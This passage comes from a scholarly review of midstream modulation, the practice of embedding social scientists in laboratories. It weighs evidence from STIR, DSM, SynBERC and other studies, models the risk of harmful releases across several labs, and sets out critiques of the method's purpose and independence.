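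Fisher and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that large patterns in technology arise from the interactions of small groups, which ultimately depend on what individuals do every day. A change in everyday practice could therefore affect these larger patterns. But small changes in many laboratories can also cancel out, and nothing in the mechanism favours the changes a society would want. Their 2006 paper is more cautious than the six-step argument. In it, they accept that outsiders can influence technology, and they expect no single approach to have a lasting effect unless others operate alongside it.

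A simple calculation shows how much the kind of harm matters. If ten laboratories are working on the same technology, and each independently has a 30 per cent chance of releasing a harmful design, the chance that none of them does so is 0.7 to the tenth power, or about 2.8 per cent. The chance of at least one release is therefore about 97.2 per cent. Now suppose modulation lowers the risk at some of the laboratories to 10 per cent.

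| Laboratories that lower their risk to 10% | Chance of at least one release | Average number of releases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.2% | 3.0 |
| One | 96.4% | 2.8 |
| Five | 90.1% | 2.0 |
| Nine | 72.9% | 1.2 |
| All ten | 65.1% | 1.0 |

The first laboratory to change cuts its own risk by two thirds but lowers the overall risk by less than one percentage point, because its restraint matters only if the other nine all hold back too, which happens about 4 per cent of the time. The tenth laboratory to change lowers the overall risk by nearly eight percentage points, because by then the other nine are much more likely to all hold back. Embedded scholars who work in only a few willing laboratories therefore do little to lower the overall risk.

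Direct control does no better if it reaches only one laboratory. A government that closed one of the ten would still face a 96.0 per cent chance of a release. A binding rule has an advantage because it can apply to all ten at once. Supporters of modulation need a way to work at the same scale, such as professional training, shared technical standards or, in AI, agreements among companies.

The effect of one laboratory's change also depends on how many laboratories there are. With three instead of ten, the change would lower the chance of a release from 65.7 to 55.9 per cent. If only the three leading AI companies could build a dangerous system, a change of practice inside any one of them would be valuable. It becomes less valuable with each open-weight developer that can also build one.

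Real laboratories influence one another, which can help or hurt. Researchers read the same papers and change employers, so a safer method that works well in one laboratory may spread to the rest without any scholar visiting them. But rivals might also take more risks when a competitor holds back. If the other nine laboratories each let their risk rise from 30 to 32 per cent, they would cancel the benefit of the first one's change.

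The prospects are better for harms that add up. Suppose the ten laboratories each release 30 kilograms of solvent a year into a river. If one cuts its release to 10 kilograms, the river receives 20 kilograms less than it otherwise would, whatever the other nine do. For such harms, modulation in a single laboratory is useful in proportion to that laboratory's share of the problem.

The same distinction helps explain why control succeeded with CFCs and failed with encryption. Every tonne of CFCs that a factory did not make spared some ozone, so the treaty could work despite smuggling. The encryption rules had to stop every copy of PGP from leaving the country, because one escaped copy was enough to supply everyone else. AI can cause harm of either kind. If a bank's engineers make its lending software fairer, they help each applicant the old version would have wrongly refused, even if no other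 bank does the same. A developer that withholds the weights of a dangerous model achieves much less if another company publishes an equally capable one three months later.

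## What the laboratory and company studies found

The calculations above assumed that modulation makes a laboratory less likely to release something harmful. Studies of laboratories and companies only partly test this assumption, because a conversation with a scholar can have four different effects and most of the studies examined only some of them.

The detergent research described earlier can illustrate all four. A researcher who notices that people will eat from the plates shows awareness, and weighing this when choosing the next experiment is deliberation. Testing the dry part of the washing cycle as well as the wet part is a change in practice. A detergent that leaves fewer particles on the plates would be a change in the technology, and perhaps in people's health. A researcher can stop at any of these stages, and evidence is harder to collect for the later ones. An interviewer can ask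 about awareness in an hour, but somebody has to examine the detergent to learn whether it improved.

### Thirty studies in thirteen countries

The broadest results come from STIR. The US National Science Foundation gave the programme $543,030 between April 2009 and March 2014, according to Arizona Board of Regents' *Socio-Technical Integration Research (STIR)*. Its scholars completed 30 studies in 13 countries, in laboratories working on nanotechnology, synthetic biology, neuroscience and other new fields. In the programme's final report, Fisher states that researchers in 93 per cent of the studies (28 of 30) came to see their work differently and thought in new ways about its place in society. In 83 per cent (25 studies) they deliberated more about values, and in 66 per cent (20 studies) they adjusted their procedures or the direction of their research. Fisher gives no figure for changes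 in a technology or in society.

Fisher and Guston describe some of the cases behind these percentages. One participant told the philosopher Antonio Calleja-López that there were no politics in the laboratory, but when Calleja-López asked about a technical diagram the participant had drawn, the participant began pointing to places on it where there were politics. Another philosopher, Federica Lucivero, noticed that an American laboratory justified its long-term research with two contradictory visions. When she told the group, the director acknowledged a possible tension and suggested that it might soon be time to reconsider the agenda. The genetics laboratory where Conley learned to copy DNA started a newsletter for patients.

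People outside the laboratory could at least read the newsletter, but other changes mainly helped the researchers. One group, for example, shortened a treatment process by nearly 15 hours. Fisher presents the time saved as a gain in efficiency on top of the greater attention to society, but does not divide the 66 per cent by who benefited. The percentage therefore measures how often scholars recorded an adjustment, and is much weaker evidence of how often an adjustment mattered to anyone besides the researchers.

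Scholars used the decision protocol often to structure the conversations in 11 studies, occasionally in another 11, and not at all in 8. The table converts Fisher's percentages back into numbers of studies.

| Use of the protocol | Studies | Studies that recorded deliberation about society | Studies that recorded adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Often or occasionally | 22 | 21 (95%) | 20 (about 90%) |
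| Not at all | 8 | 4 (50%) | 0 |

Ten studies recorded no adjustments, including all eight that did not use the protocol. All 11 frequent users recorded adjustments, so 9 of the 11 occasional users must have done so too. Luck is very unlikely to explain the gap between users and non-users. If the protocol made no difference and the studies were independent, the chance that all eight non-users would be among the ten studies without adjustments would be about 1 in 130,000.

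This does not show that the protocol caused the adjustments, because scholars chose whether to use it. Weekly sessions require researchers who are willing to attend, and they may be readier to change something whatever the scholar asks them. Scholars who preferred to observe or criticise had less reason to use a tool designed to prompt changes. The 30 studies were also not fully independent, because STIR's ten core scholars were each to study two laboratories. The eight studies without the protocol may therefore reflect the preferences of only four or five people.

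The scholars also recorded the results themselves, and the protocol helps with recording as well as with conversation. A scholar who fills in the grid every week has a dated list of a researcher's plans and the alternatives considered, which makes a change of plan easy to spot. Without the grid, the scholar could miss the same change or fail to connect it with the conversations. The zero in the table is a reason for suspicion, since few laboratories go twelve weeks without adjusting some procedure. Fisher counted only adjustments that "correlated to the interactions", and the scholars had to judge which ones did.

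Frequent users of the protocol did only slightly better than occasional users, by 11 studies to 9, while the big drop came between occasional use and none. If repeated use changes practice, one might expect a large gap between frequent and occasional users. A few sessions may be enough to change practice, but differences between the scholars would produce the same pattern.

Fisher and Guston were fairly cautious in their 2012 annual report, calling the findings "in some cases strongly suggestive" of what the method could do. According to the programme's seminar page, STIR (2022), the research has since grown to more than 80 studies worldwide, though the percentages above cover only the original 30.

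### First-order and second-order learning in Delft and Tempe

For his two STIR studies, Schuurbiers worked with eight doctoral students in molecular biology, four at Delft in the autumn of 2008 and four at Arizona State University in Tempe the following spring. He followed two students at each university for twelve weeks, spending 8 to 12 hours a week in the laboratory. The other four were controls, whom he interviewed only at the beginning and the end.

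Schuurbiers distinguished first-order learning, in which researchers improve their work within values and theories they already accept, from second-order learning, in which they question those values and theories. A student who finds a safer way to handle a chemical has achieved first-order learning, while one who asks whether the experiment is worth doing, and by whose standards, is attempting second-order learning.

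Much of the first-order learning was about efficiency. One student found a calculation error while preparing to explain his work to Schuurbiers and, at about the same time, to a group meeting. Another realised from a chart he and Schuurbiers had drawn of his research that he was pursuing too many lines at once. Schuurbiers also suggested improvements, such as mixing a solution in larger batches, though the students had often thought of them already. It is hard to know how much credit he deserves even for the successes, because the student who found the error said that both Schuurbiers and the group meeting had forced him to think.

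The best-known change concerned lab coats. Several students wore one glove over another to keep acrylamide, a toxic chemical, off their skin, and then opened cupboards without taking the outer glove off. Schuurbiers mentioned this when he presented his findings at his last meeting with the group. The group then argued fiercely about safety rules, especially the rule on lab coats, which nobody seemed to obey. A few days later he heard that several people were wearing their coats again. One of them had been meaning to do so for some time, despite expecting some colleagues to be surprised, and started after seeing someone else in a coat.

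Schuurbiers points out that his visit achieved something the regulations had not. The researchers made a real change in their behaviour under no threat of punishment. But this was first-order learning, since the group was returning to a rule whose purpose it already accepted, and the benefit went to the researchers who wore the coats. The decision protocol also played little direct part in the change. Schuurbiers told a whole group what he had seen it doing wrong, as a tactful safety inspector might have done, and the researchers then watched one another.

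The conversation about the mouse gene is his example of second-order learning. After the student admitted some unease about putting human DNA into a microbe, the two of them discussed the assumptions behind that unease, although they did not need to do so to choose a gene. If a gene is only a sequence of chemical units, it is puzzling that synthetic copies do not always work as well as natural ones. They also discussed whether using human material could be wrong in itself or only because of its consequences.

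Schuurbiers and the students argued at greater length about the usefulness of research. The students were sure that society benefits from science, but much less sure that it would benefit from their own projects. They said nobody can predict which research will prove useful, so demands for social relevance would hold science back. Schuurbiers replied that most of their projects depended on private money and had to deliver practical applications. He asked how an investor with limited funds should choose between two projects if usefulness is unpredictable. The students accepted that a funder needs some test of relevance, which contradicted what they had just said. One of them suggested leaving the choice to politicians because they represent the people. Schuurbiers asked this student whether he would give up his job if most people opposed genetic modification, and the student was no longer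 sure.

In these exchanges, the students examined beliefs they had previously relied on, which is good evidence of awareness and deliberation but not of changed practice. Schuurbiers places the value of the exchanges in the reflection rather than in directly observable changes, and STIR's own scholars disagree about how much second-order learning the method achieves. Schuurbiers also concluded that first-order learning, such as the talk about batch sizes, probably has to come first, because the students were willing to discuss the purpose of science with someone who had been useful to their experiments.

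Schuurbiers does not compare the controls' final interviews with those of the students he followed, though doing so could have made the results much stronger. He quotes the controls mainly to show that all eight began with similar views. Readers therefore cannot tell whether twelve weeks of ordinary doctoral research would have changed the students' answers anyway. He warns against generalising from such a small group.

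Evidence about how long the changes lasted is limited. A year and a half after the Tempe study, the laboratory's director told the STIR team that some changes had "stuck" and others had not. The director thought changes lasted only when they related to the student's own reasons for doing the research. This fits the Colorado study, where work on the cleaner catalyst also led to a dissertation. If the director is right, changes that benefit only other people are unlikely to last.

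### Five researchers at DSM

University students may have more freedom to reflect than people whose employer expects a product. Flipse, van der Sanden and Osseweijer (2012), in *Midstream Modulation in Biotechnology Industry*, tried the method at DSM, a Dutch science company with more than 22,000 employees. DSM assigned five researchers from one project to the study, and all five agreed to take part. Their team was designing a micro-organism to make a chemical from renewable materials instead of petroleum. Between October 2009 and early 2010, Flipse held ten weekly sessions with each researcher and interviewed each one before and after, recording about 60 hours in total. The decision protocol already had social and technical perspectives, and Flipse and colleagues added an economic one.

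The study reports that all five researchers became more aware of the social and ethical side of their work. The lead geneticist is the clearest case. At the start he could not think of any ethical or social issue from the previous year, although his work involved genetically modifying organisms. Three months later he named both possible objections to genetic modification and the aim of a greener process. The other comparisons are weaker. The researcher in charge of purification had already described the project's environmental aims well in the first interview, so there was little room for improvement. Another researcher first thought that the project leader decided the direction of the research and later thought the team did, a change that has more to do with how the team was run than with the effects of its work on society.

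Flipse and colleagues also list one prominent "deliberate" modulation for each researcher. The table adds who stood to gain from it.

| Researcher's job | Deliberate change | Who stood to gain |
|---|---|---|
| Genetics | Used business and sustainability arguments to get management's permission to speak at a conference | The researcher and DSM, and other scientists if the talk was informative |
| Computer modelling | Looked for better arguments to win the team over to a research method | The researcher and the team |
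| Fermentation | Organised a symposium for colleagues on communicating results, including sustainability | DSM's reputation, and the public if it received better information |
| Purification | Planned to collect information on production, including sustainability, to persuade managers to use a certain machine | The project, and the environment if the machine caused less pollution |
| Quality control | Concluded that an independent organisation should check the sustainability calculations, which DSM also arranges | DSM's credibility, and customers who rely on the figures |

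At least three of the five changes were attempts to persuade managers or colleagues, and the symposium was partly one too. In the geneticist's case, DSM's business department had cancelled his poster at a scientific meeting because it did not want to reveal the technology so early. He had argued that sharing results was good for science. He later received permission to speak, and explained that DSM needed to convince the market that its process was greener than a competing one. He had learned to present his wish in terms the company valued, a useful skill but one only loosely connected with the public interest.

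The independent check seems most likely to serve people outside the company, since a firm benefits from flattering figures about its own product. But the researcher's stated reason was that customers should trust the company, and it is unclear whether the conversations led DSM to commission any check it would not have commissioned anyway.

Persuasion inside a firm can still serve society. Purification used a major part of the energy in the whole production process, so a better machine might have done more for the climate than interviews could. Flipse and colleagues do not report whether DSM used the machine, and they record no change to the micro-organism or the product as a result of the sessions. The project was also an easy case in one respect, because DSM wanted to sell a greener chemical and nobody had to choose between the environment and the company's plans.

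Flipse and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have learned to give answers that pleased the interviewer. They reply that the geneticist did change how he argued with management and that the symposium did take place. This answers the concern in those two cases, but not for plans and changed opinions. They also warn that the method must leave room for criticism if it is to be more than a public relations tool. All five participants came to see the sessions as part of their work, and one thought they had saved time elsewhere. DSM's managers saw the value for individuals but had hoped for a more general benefit to the company.

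Twelve weeks is a long commitment for a business, and Flipse and van de Loo (2018), in *Responsible innovation during front-end development*, tested a five-week version with three project leaders in the Dutch process industry. Only three of the five weekly meetings used the decision protocol. To save time, the visitor started from an existing list of 47 things that can complicate an engineering project, such as political influence and outside interest groups. Flipse and van de Loo found that the conversations broadened and deepened what the project leaders considered. This finding concerns deliberation, and the study again had no comparison group.

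### Researchers in the pandemic

The 2026 study of German COVID-19 researchers used the same basic design as the earlier ones, and four people completed the twelve weeks. Yaddanapudi and colleagues sort the results into changes of awareness, attitude and behaviour. One participant became convinced that public engagement was worthwhile and resolved to present at an open day. Another at first wanted scientists to make their data easier for the public to understand. By the end, this participant talked about how frightened, frustrated and angry people had been during the pandemic, and about scientists' responsibility to communicate better.

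Two changes went beyond opinions and plans. One participant looked for ways to make the project's product cheaper, having recognised that cost affects who can use it. Another started to redistribute project money within their own research group. The second is probably more convincing evidence of the scholar's influence, since engineers consider cost anyway, while a doctoral or postdoctoral researcher has little obvious reason to take on the group's budget. Both are still first-order changes in the published account. Yaddanapudi and colleagues are saving the fuller story of the funding decision for a forthcoming book.

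What caused these changes is hard to tell. The participant who came round to public engagement said that the public's kind responses to the research had been encouraging. Such responses can change a scientist's mind without a decision protocol, although the weekly sessions may have made the participant more likely to notice them. Yaddanapudi and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot neatly separate the effects of the sessions from ordinary professional development. Their abstract claims only that the exercises "documented, and in some cases stimulated" changes.

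They also argue that such conversations can build public trust and help turn research into effective health policy. The study provides no direct evidence for either claim, since they did not survey the public or track whether the research affected policy. Scientists who feel more sympathy for frightened people may well communicate better with them, but testing this would require asking the people who listened.

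### Two trials of discussion in laboratories

Another line of research has better methods but a narrower subject. In *A randomized trial of a lab-embedded discourse intervention to improve research ethics*, Plemmons, Baranski, Harp and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned working university laboratories to a discussion programme or a control group. The programme trained members to give one another reasons for how they handled data and decided who should be an author on a paper. The trial dealt with research conduct and did not examine how a laboratory's discoveries might affect society. It is relevant here because it tested whether structured conversation at work changes how scientists talk to one another.

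It did, according to their answers to questionnaires, but the trial did not examine whether their research practices also changed. Plemmons, Esterling and Gunsalus (2026), in *Deliberative Lab Communication and the Practice of Ethical Science*, therefore repeated part of the trial at the University of Illinois and added questions about practice. Nineteen laboratories with 107 participating members completed the study. Each laboratory held one discussion, lasting about 90 minutes, on how it managed data. The facilitator was not an expert in data management and offered no advice, much like an embedded scholar. Members filled in a questionnaire two to three weeks before the discussion and again about four months after it.

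Because the Illinois study had no random assignment, Plemmons and colleagues used the control group from the earlier trial. They subtracted the change in that group's answers from the change at Illinois. This removes the effects of answering the same questions twice and of the passage of time, but only if the Illinois laboratories would otherwise have changed in the same way as the control laboratories had some years earlier.

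The results are given as Cohen's *d*, the size of a difference divided by the ordinary spread of people's answers. Researchers conventionally call 0.8 a large effect. Members became more likely to see discussion of ethics as relevant to their work (1.02) and to describe discussions as respectful (1.07). They reported a better understanding of the reasons for a data management plan (1.57) and fewer disagreements about research practices and data (−1.45). The estimate for putting the plan into practice was also large (1.15) but less certain, with an 87 per cent probability that the effect was above zero. The other four estimates nearly matched those of the randomised trial.

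The laboratories' documents changed much less. Twelve laboratories supplied a written plan or something similar both before and after the discussion. Nine had changed nothing relevant, and two had made only minor additions. The last had submitted a fairly standard plan the first time, but the second time its director claimed not to have a written plan and sent "a quick overview of how I see the world in my lab".

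In later interviews, several participants doubted that the written plan was what mattered. One laboratory director described better arrangements for sharing equipment and finding stored data. A graduate student recalled that the group had never really agreed to follow its plan, but decided to after discussing it. A laboratory can improve its habits without editing a document. But only 9 of the 54 people invited gave interviews, and Plemmons and colleagues did not set out to measure behaviour, so the unchanged documents are their strongest evidence of what laboratories did.

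Such large effects from a single 90-minute meeting should also make readers a little wary. Random assignment in the first trial ensured that the two groups were similar at the start, but people who had attended a meeting about good discussions may have been more inclined to report that their own discussions were good. It is also debatable whether fewer disagreements are an improvement, since an argument in Schuurbiers's laboratory led people to start wearing lab coats again.

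Other research on scientific conduct has found the same gap between thinking and doing. In *Research integrity in practice*, members of a research team reflected on their regular conversations about ethical dilemmas. They frequently reported greater awareness, but only one described a concrete change in research practice, which was reducing the number of interviews, partly to spare participants and avoid collecting unnecessary data. In *Effects of a novel responsible conduct of research training* (2026), a revised course raised scientists' scores on professional decision-making, but an extra exercise meant to help them apply these skills at work did not increase their reported use of the skills.

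### What a stronger test would need

Of the four effects, awareness has the most support, because researchers in many countries describe their work differently after a few months with a scholar. The evidence for deliberation is also fairly good, and the randomised trial strengthens it for research conduct. The lab coats and the Colorado catalyst show that changes in practice occur, but no study has measured how many would have happened without the scholar. None of these studies has shown that modulation made a finished technology safer or left the public better off.

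The missing comparison matters most for judging changes in practice, because laboratories change what they do all the time. A better trial would recruit laboratories first and then randomly assign scholars to half of them. The other half would also have a visitor, who would ask each week about saving time and money but never about society. This design would separate the effect of the social questions from the benefit of explaining work to an attentive outsider, which seems useful in itself, as the student with the calculating error discovered.

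The investigators would have to define what counts as a relevant change before the trial began. Otherwise a 15-hour saving, a newsletter and a safer chemical would all count equally as adjustments. People who did not know which laboratories had received which visitor could then look for the changes in purchase orders, laboratory notebooks and waste records, so the count would not depend on the scholar's own judgement. Checking again after 18 months or more would show which changes had lasted.

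The necessary size depends on how often laboratories make such changes anyway. Suppose 30 per cent would make them with the ordinary visitor and 60 per cent with the embedded scholar. By the usual statistical standards, a trial would need about 42 laboratories in each group, or 84 in total, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The STIR network had studied roughly that many by 2022. If the scholar raised the rate only from 50 to 60 per cent, the trial would need nearly 390 in each group.

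The staff time needed for the smaller trial looks manageable. At Schuurbiers's 8 to 12 hours a week for twelve weeks, visiting 84 laboratories would take about 8,000 to 12,000 hours, or perhaps four to seven years of full-time work divided among several people. Recruitment could be harder. Plemmons and colleagues wrote to 968 laboratory heads to recruit 19 laboratories, and at that rate researchers would have to write to about 4,300 heads to recruit 84. The volunteers might also be more receptive than most, so the result would apply mainly to laboratories willing to take part.

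Even this trial would show only whether practice changed. To study effects on the technology itself, investigators would need to work with teams whose products are only a year or two from use, and measure the energy a process consumes or the chemicals workers breathe in. They would also need to include projects where the socially better option is slower or more expensive, because in most of the successes so far, the interests of the researcher or the company matched everyone else's.

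## Objections about power, purpose and independence

Even if a good trial showed that embedded scholars change what laboratories do, it would not show that the changes were worth making, or that a visiting scholar and a chemist were the right people to decide on them. Several of the sharpest critics on these points have been embedded scholars themselves.

### Modulation towards what?

Schot and Rip raised the problem of purpose in 1997, before midstream modulation had a name. They called modulation "an empty phrase if one does not specify the goals or criteria" behind it, a line that Fisher and colleagues quote. Helping engineers notice more considerations and options makes them better at pursuing whatever goals they already have. For example, when smokers began to worry about their health, cigarette companies developed "light" cigarettes with tiny holes in the filter, which gave low tar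 readings on testing machines. Smokers compensated by inhaling more deeply, and the new cigarettes were no safer. The engineers had deliberately responded to a social consideration, so their work fits the definition of midstream modulation.

Fisher and colleagues left the choice of goals open, allowing them to be explicit or implicit and to come from inside or outside the laboratory. They thought it too early to argue about which principles engineers should follow, because engineers first had to see how any such principle could make sense in their work. They also suggested presenting reflection as an aid to the researchers' existing goals. This is probably a good way to get into a laboratory, but it favors those goals over others. At DSM, for instance, the geneticist who wanted to share his results learned to argue for doing so in terms of the company's market.

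Schuurbiers's partial answer is the duty to reflect, the only norm he brought to his conversations. The topics varied widely. He asked students why a freezer was locked, whether they would follow a line of research against their investor's interests, and whether scientific facts describe the world as it is. He sorted the topics into categories only afterwards. A scholar who arrived with a list of approved issues would probably have missed some of them. But a duty to reflect does not tell anyone what to do next, so a cigarette engineer could reflect sincerely and then go back to drilling holes in filters.

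Practitioners can fill this gap by stating their goals. The biorefinery designers, for example, could compare their decisions with a list of other people's values, which gave them a standard they could fail to meet. However, the designers themselves chose whose values to include.

Midstream modulation is therefore incomplete, because it needs a separate account of which purposes are worth pursuing. Regulation needs one too, since a legislature can pass a bad law. But legislators have to defend their aims in public and can lose their seats, while a chemist and a visiting scholar answer to hardly anybody for the aims they choose.

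### A guest in the laboratory

Schuurbiers acknowledges that the embedded scholar is in a weak position, as a guest who depends on the hosts' acceptance and cannot let criticism spoil relations with them. This may not matter while the researchers find the visits useful. But if the two sides strongly disagree about values, the scholar has no "jurisdiction", a term he credits to Anthony Stavrianakis, an anthropologist and fellow STIR scholar. Schuurbiers criticised one group's careless use of gloves at the last of its meetings he attended, when he least needed its goodwill.

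The method may work best where it is least needed, because a laboratory with something to hide can refuse to admit a scholar or end the visits when they become uncomfortable.

The best reply is that researchers are candid with a visiting scholar because the scholar has no power over them. The Delft student might not have mentioned his unease about human DNA to somebody who could stop his experiment, and people tend to put on their lab coats when a safety inspector walks in. On this view, the scholar should learn what an inspector would not hear, and someone else should hold the authority. This division of labour is sensible where someone else does hold it. But the limit is inherent in midstream modulation, because no redesign of the visits can give the scholar both the researchers' complete candour and the power to overrule them.

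An embedded scholar can also lack independence, which is a different problem and easier to correct. In *Caring for nanotechnology?*, Viseu (2015) describes her three years as the in-house social scientist at the Cornell NanoScale Facility, where outside researchers make tiny structures and devices. The facility led a national network funded by the National Science Foundation, which had asked applicants to consider nanotechnology's social and ethical implications. Viseu hoped to study how the facility worked and develop new ways of collaborating with its staff. At her job interview, the director asked her to name the implications of nanotechnology, and she replied that nobody could without further study.

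Viseu was the only social scientist in a facility with about 30 full-time staff, and the facility paid her. Its director told her that 95 per cent of the budget went on infrastructure, and "that's why there's only one of you and not 5 of you". A colleague was teaching her to make nanoscale structures in the cleanroom. The day after her first night there, she heard that the director would list the visit as outreach in the facility's yearly report, as if she were a member of the public. At a staff meeting about safety videos, she suggested asking the facility's users which machines gave them trouble. The room went silent, and the manager said they could perhaps talk to "accommodating" users, who were not necessarily the ones having trouble.

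On another occasion, she gave a talk that drew on her observations of the facility, keeping to general topics to avoid singling anyone out. At the next staff meeting, the director said that she was writing everything down and that people should be careful what they said in front of her. Her managers also insisted that she build an online database of publications on nanotechnology and society, although other groups were already doing this. The database had the advantage that the facility could count its entries, and it was always the main item in the reports on her area for the National Science Foundation.

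Viseu concluded that the facility wanted her to "observe but not disturb", and that such posts, as institutions currently arrange them, are "designed to fail". This is her own account of one workplace, although she says that many others, mostly women, told her of similar experiences. When she announced that she was leaving for a university job in Canada, the managers asked her to stay another six months, so they apparently did not think the post had failed. If they wanted a database and no disturbance, they had reason to be satisfied.

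Much of this criticism is an argument against employing a critic on the host's payroll, which midstream modulation does not require. Viseu did not use the decision protocol, and STIR's scholars had a separate grant and usually left after twelve weeks. She recommends hiring teams instead of lone individuals, letting them define their own work, having other social scientists evaluate it and keeping their funding out of the host's control. She would base the funding on the ELSI programme, which awarded grants through its own administration, though she acknowledges that ELSI was not independent enough either. Midstream modulation was partly a reaction against ELSI's distance from the laboratory, but after three years inside a laboratory, Viseu wanted to restore some of that distance.

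### The break at SynBERC

A more ambitious collaboration broke down at the Synthetic Biology Engineering Research Center, or SynBERC, a coalition of university laboratories led from Berkeley. Synthetic biologists try to design and build living things, such as microbes that produce fuel. The National Science Foundation gave the centre about $23.3 million and required it to study the ethical, social and security aspects of its work. In 2006 the anthropologist Paul Rabinow and his colleague Gaymon Bennett took on designing a successor to ELSI there.

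Rabinow and Bennett argued in *From Bio-Ethics to Human Practice* that real collaboration between biologists and anthropologists needs "more than observation and advice". They wanted the two groups to work on shared problems as equals. *Review of 'Designing Human Practices'* (Balmer and Bulpin, 2014), which discusses Rabinow and Bennett's book about the project, describes this ambition as an almost complete change in how scientists see themselves and their work. Scientists would judge their research by whether it helped people to flourish, and apply standards such as justice and dignity to daily life in the laboratory as well as to the eventual products.

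The biologists mostly kept expecting a conventional study of ethical implications, and the funder grew impatient. GMWatch's *Lab fight raises U.S. security issues* (2011) reproduces a New York Times report on what followed. In March 2010 the National Science Foundation complained that parts of the security research seemed "primarily observational" and called for a change in leadership. Six months later the bioengineer Drew Endy, already the centre's strategic director, replaced Rabinow as head of this work. Rabinow resigned from the centre in July 2011. Three of his doctoral students also left, and Stavrianakis was among those who resigned.

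The two sides blamed each other. Rabinow said he had proposed practical ways to improve security and the scientists had largely ignored them. He feared that somebody could order harmless-looking pieces of DNA and assemble them into a deadly virus. Jay Keasling, the centre's director, thought this "kind of far-fetched" and said Rabinow had failed to do the job. Kevin Costa, the administrative director, complained that Rabinow never wrote a safety handbook the scientists could understand. Costa also gave the most believable explanation of the stalemate. He said the biologists were waiting for Rabinow to lead while Rabinow waited for them to show some enthusiasm.

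Whoever was right, the centre could replace Rabinow, and he could not make it adopt any security measure. Viseu notes that Rabinow and Bennett also reported being the only ones who depended entirely on the centre for their funding. Their dispute with the centre was the strong disagreement about values that Schuurbiers warned of, and it concerned a much greater danger than dirty gloves. However, SynBERC did not use STIR's method, and a supporter of STIR could fairly say that Rabinow and Bennett asked for too much at once, whereas Schuurbiers first made himself useful to the students' experiments. But a scholar who starts so modestly may never do more than help.

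### The antibiotic project in Basel

Stavrianakis argues that this happened to him. He tried STIR's method in a Swiss laboratory in 2009, while he was a student of Rabinow's. In *From Anthropologist to Actant (and Back to Anthropology)* (2015), he recalls that Fisher used the story of the Colorado catalyst to train the ten scholars that January, and told them to "give the lie" to the belief that social scientists slow research down. A change that pleased the laboratory would therefore count as a success, while one that delayed an experiment for good reasons might look like a failure.

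The Basel laboratory modified cells and proteins to make valuable chemicals. Its members associated ethics with stem cells, so they thought their work with bacteria raised no ethical issues. One of them told Stavrianakis, "I don't need any justification." Stavrianakis took out a blank protocol sheet more than a hundred times during his stay.

One of the sheets concerned an antibiotic. A researcher whom Stavrianakis calls Giovanni was improving a process for making its precursor. Doctors were not using this class of antibiotic because it was too expensive to produce. The laboratory's director, who had started the project some years earlier, said students found such work easy to care about because it was "related to saving lives".

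Under "opportunity", Stavrianakis wrote down the question of how to bring the drug to market. Giovanni's main consideration was that few pharmaceutical companies were investing in antibiotics, although he expected them to do so once drug resistance became serious enough. When Stavrianakis asked what else he could do, Giovanni answered that the laboratory could make enough of the drug for clinical trials and look for a pharmaceutical partner. It could also approach cosmetics companies, because the drug worked against acne.

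Stavrianakis was struck by how easily Giovanni moved from a global health crisis to skin care. Giovanni showed no sign in the conversation of feeling any conflict between the two. Stavrianakis typed up the sheet and gave Giovanni a copy, hoping it would prompt further thought. About a week later, Giovanni said that a large local pharmaceutical company had recruited him.

The session went well by the usual measures. Giovanni named social considerations, saw more than one option and connected them, much as the Colorado researcher had. Stavrianakis objects that Giovanni already knew all this. He was good at describing his constraints and finding a way around them, and the protocol gave him another chance to do so. It did not require him to ask whether an acne treatment was an acceptable substitute for the original goal.

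This reading is a little hard on Giovanni, who said the laboratory could "also" involve cosmetics companies. Their money might have kept the process in development until a drug company wanted it. But widespread use of antibiotics against acne encourages resistant bacteria, so the commercial plan could have worsened the problem the project was meant to solve. Stavrianakis does not report that either of them raised this. A scholar who only reflects back what the researcher has said will miss such a problem whenever the researcher misses it.

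Stavrianakis concludes from his time in Basel that, because the scholar could not bring a problem into the laboratory, every conversation had to begin with what already mattered to the scientists. In his view, the scholar became a mirror, or what sociologists of science call an "actant", something that changes other things by acting on them, regardless of what it thinks. He contrasts this with the work of the sociologists Vololona Rabeharisoa and Michel Callon at the French Muscular Dystrophy Association, where patients, doctors and scientists were all concerned with the same disease, and the sociologists could help them work out what each group knew and needed.

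### Fisher's doubts about second-order learning

The STIR scholars argued about this when they met in the summer of 2010 to compare results. Schuurbiers presented two examples of second-order learning: the student's choice between the human and the mouse gene, and a conversation about what would follow if scientists could routinely build whole organisms from synthetic genes.

Fisher dismissed the second example, which he thought showed only that the participant found the conversations useful. He called the first "potentially interesting" because it had brought out a hidden concern. But he asked whether the concern had stayed with the student and whether anyone had later taken it up, and suggested that they might have to look for a change in practice after all. When Schuurbiers had only hunches, Fisher said that the written version had convinced him but that he was no longer convinced in any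 of these cases. Schuurbiers objected that second-order learning meant reflection on the research system, and that Fisher was now also demanding consequences. Fisher denied this, but added that consequences would be "a surefire way" to make him care.

Fisher's question was reasonable. It is easy to get a student to say something thoughtful in an interview, and the lack of evidence about later effects is a weakness of these studies. But in twelve weeks a scholar can mostly see changes in laboratory procedure, such as a new catalyst or a different way to dispose of waste. A student who comes to doubt the point of the project might act on that doubt two years later by applying for a different job. If scholars count only what they observe during the visit, they will tend to value the changes that suit the laboratory.

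Stavrianakis quotes Fisher as asking why the scholars should bother to collaborate, and worrying "that we're simply doing the modern project better". He meant that they might be making science more efficient at what it already did.

Stavrianakis considers a collaboration worthwhile only if it lets both sides name a problem, or do something, that neither could have managed before. He developed this test with Rabinow and Bennett. Few of the visits in the STIR programme would pass it, but the test is unnecessary for someone whose only aim is practical, such as reducing the nanoparticles in municipal waste.

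### Smolka's defence

Mareike Smolka, who has studied and practised this kind of collaboration, argues that STIR can be a form of criticism. In *From Affect to Action*, Smolka, Fisher and Hausstein accept that laboratories tend to treat embedded scholars as either hostile outsiders or tame insiders. They look for an alternative to these roles in moments of unease, when somebody in the collaboration senses that something does not fit. *Practicing care-as-affect and engagement-as-critique* likewise looks for a position between hostile critique and "uncritical subordination", and borrows the term "generative critique" from the philosopher of science Helen Verran.

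Generative critics bring together different ways of seeing the same thing so that both parties may come to see it differently, rather than standing back and exposing what is wrong with other people's work. According to Smolka, the decision protocol suits this purpose because the scholar and the researcher define a problem together and either may change their mind. Smolka would also hold some sessions with whole teams, allow more than twelve weeks and ask people how they feel about their options.

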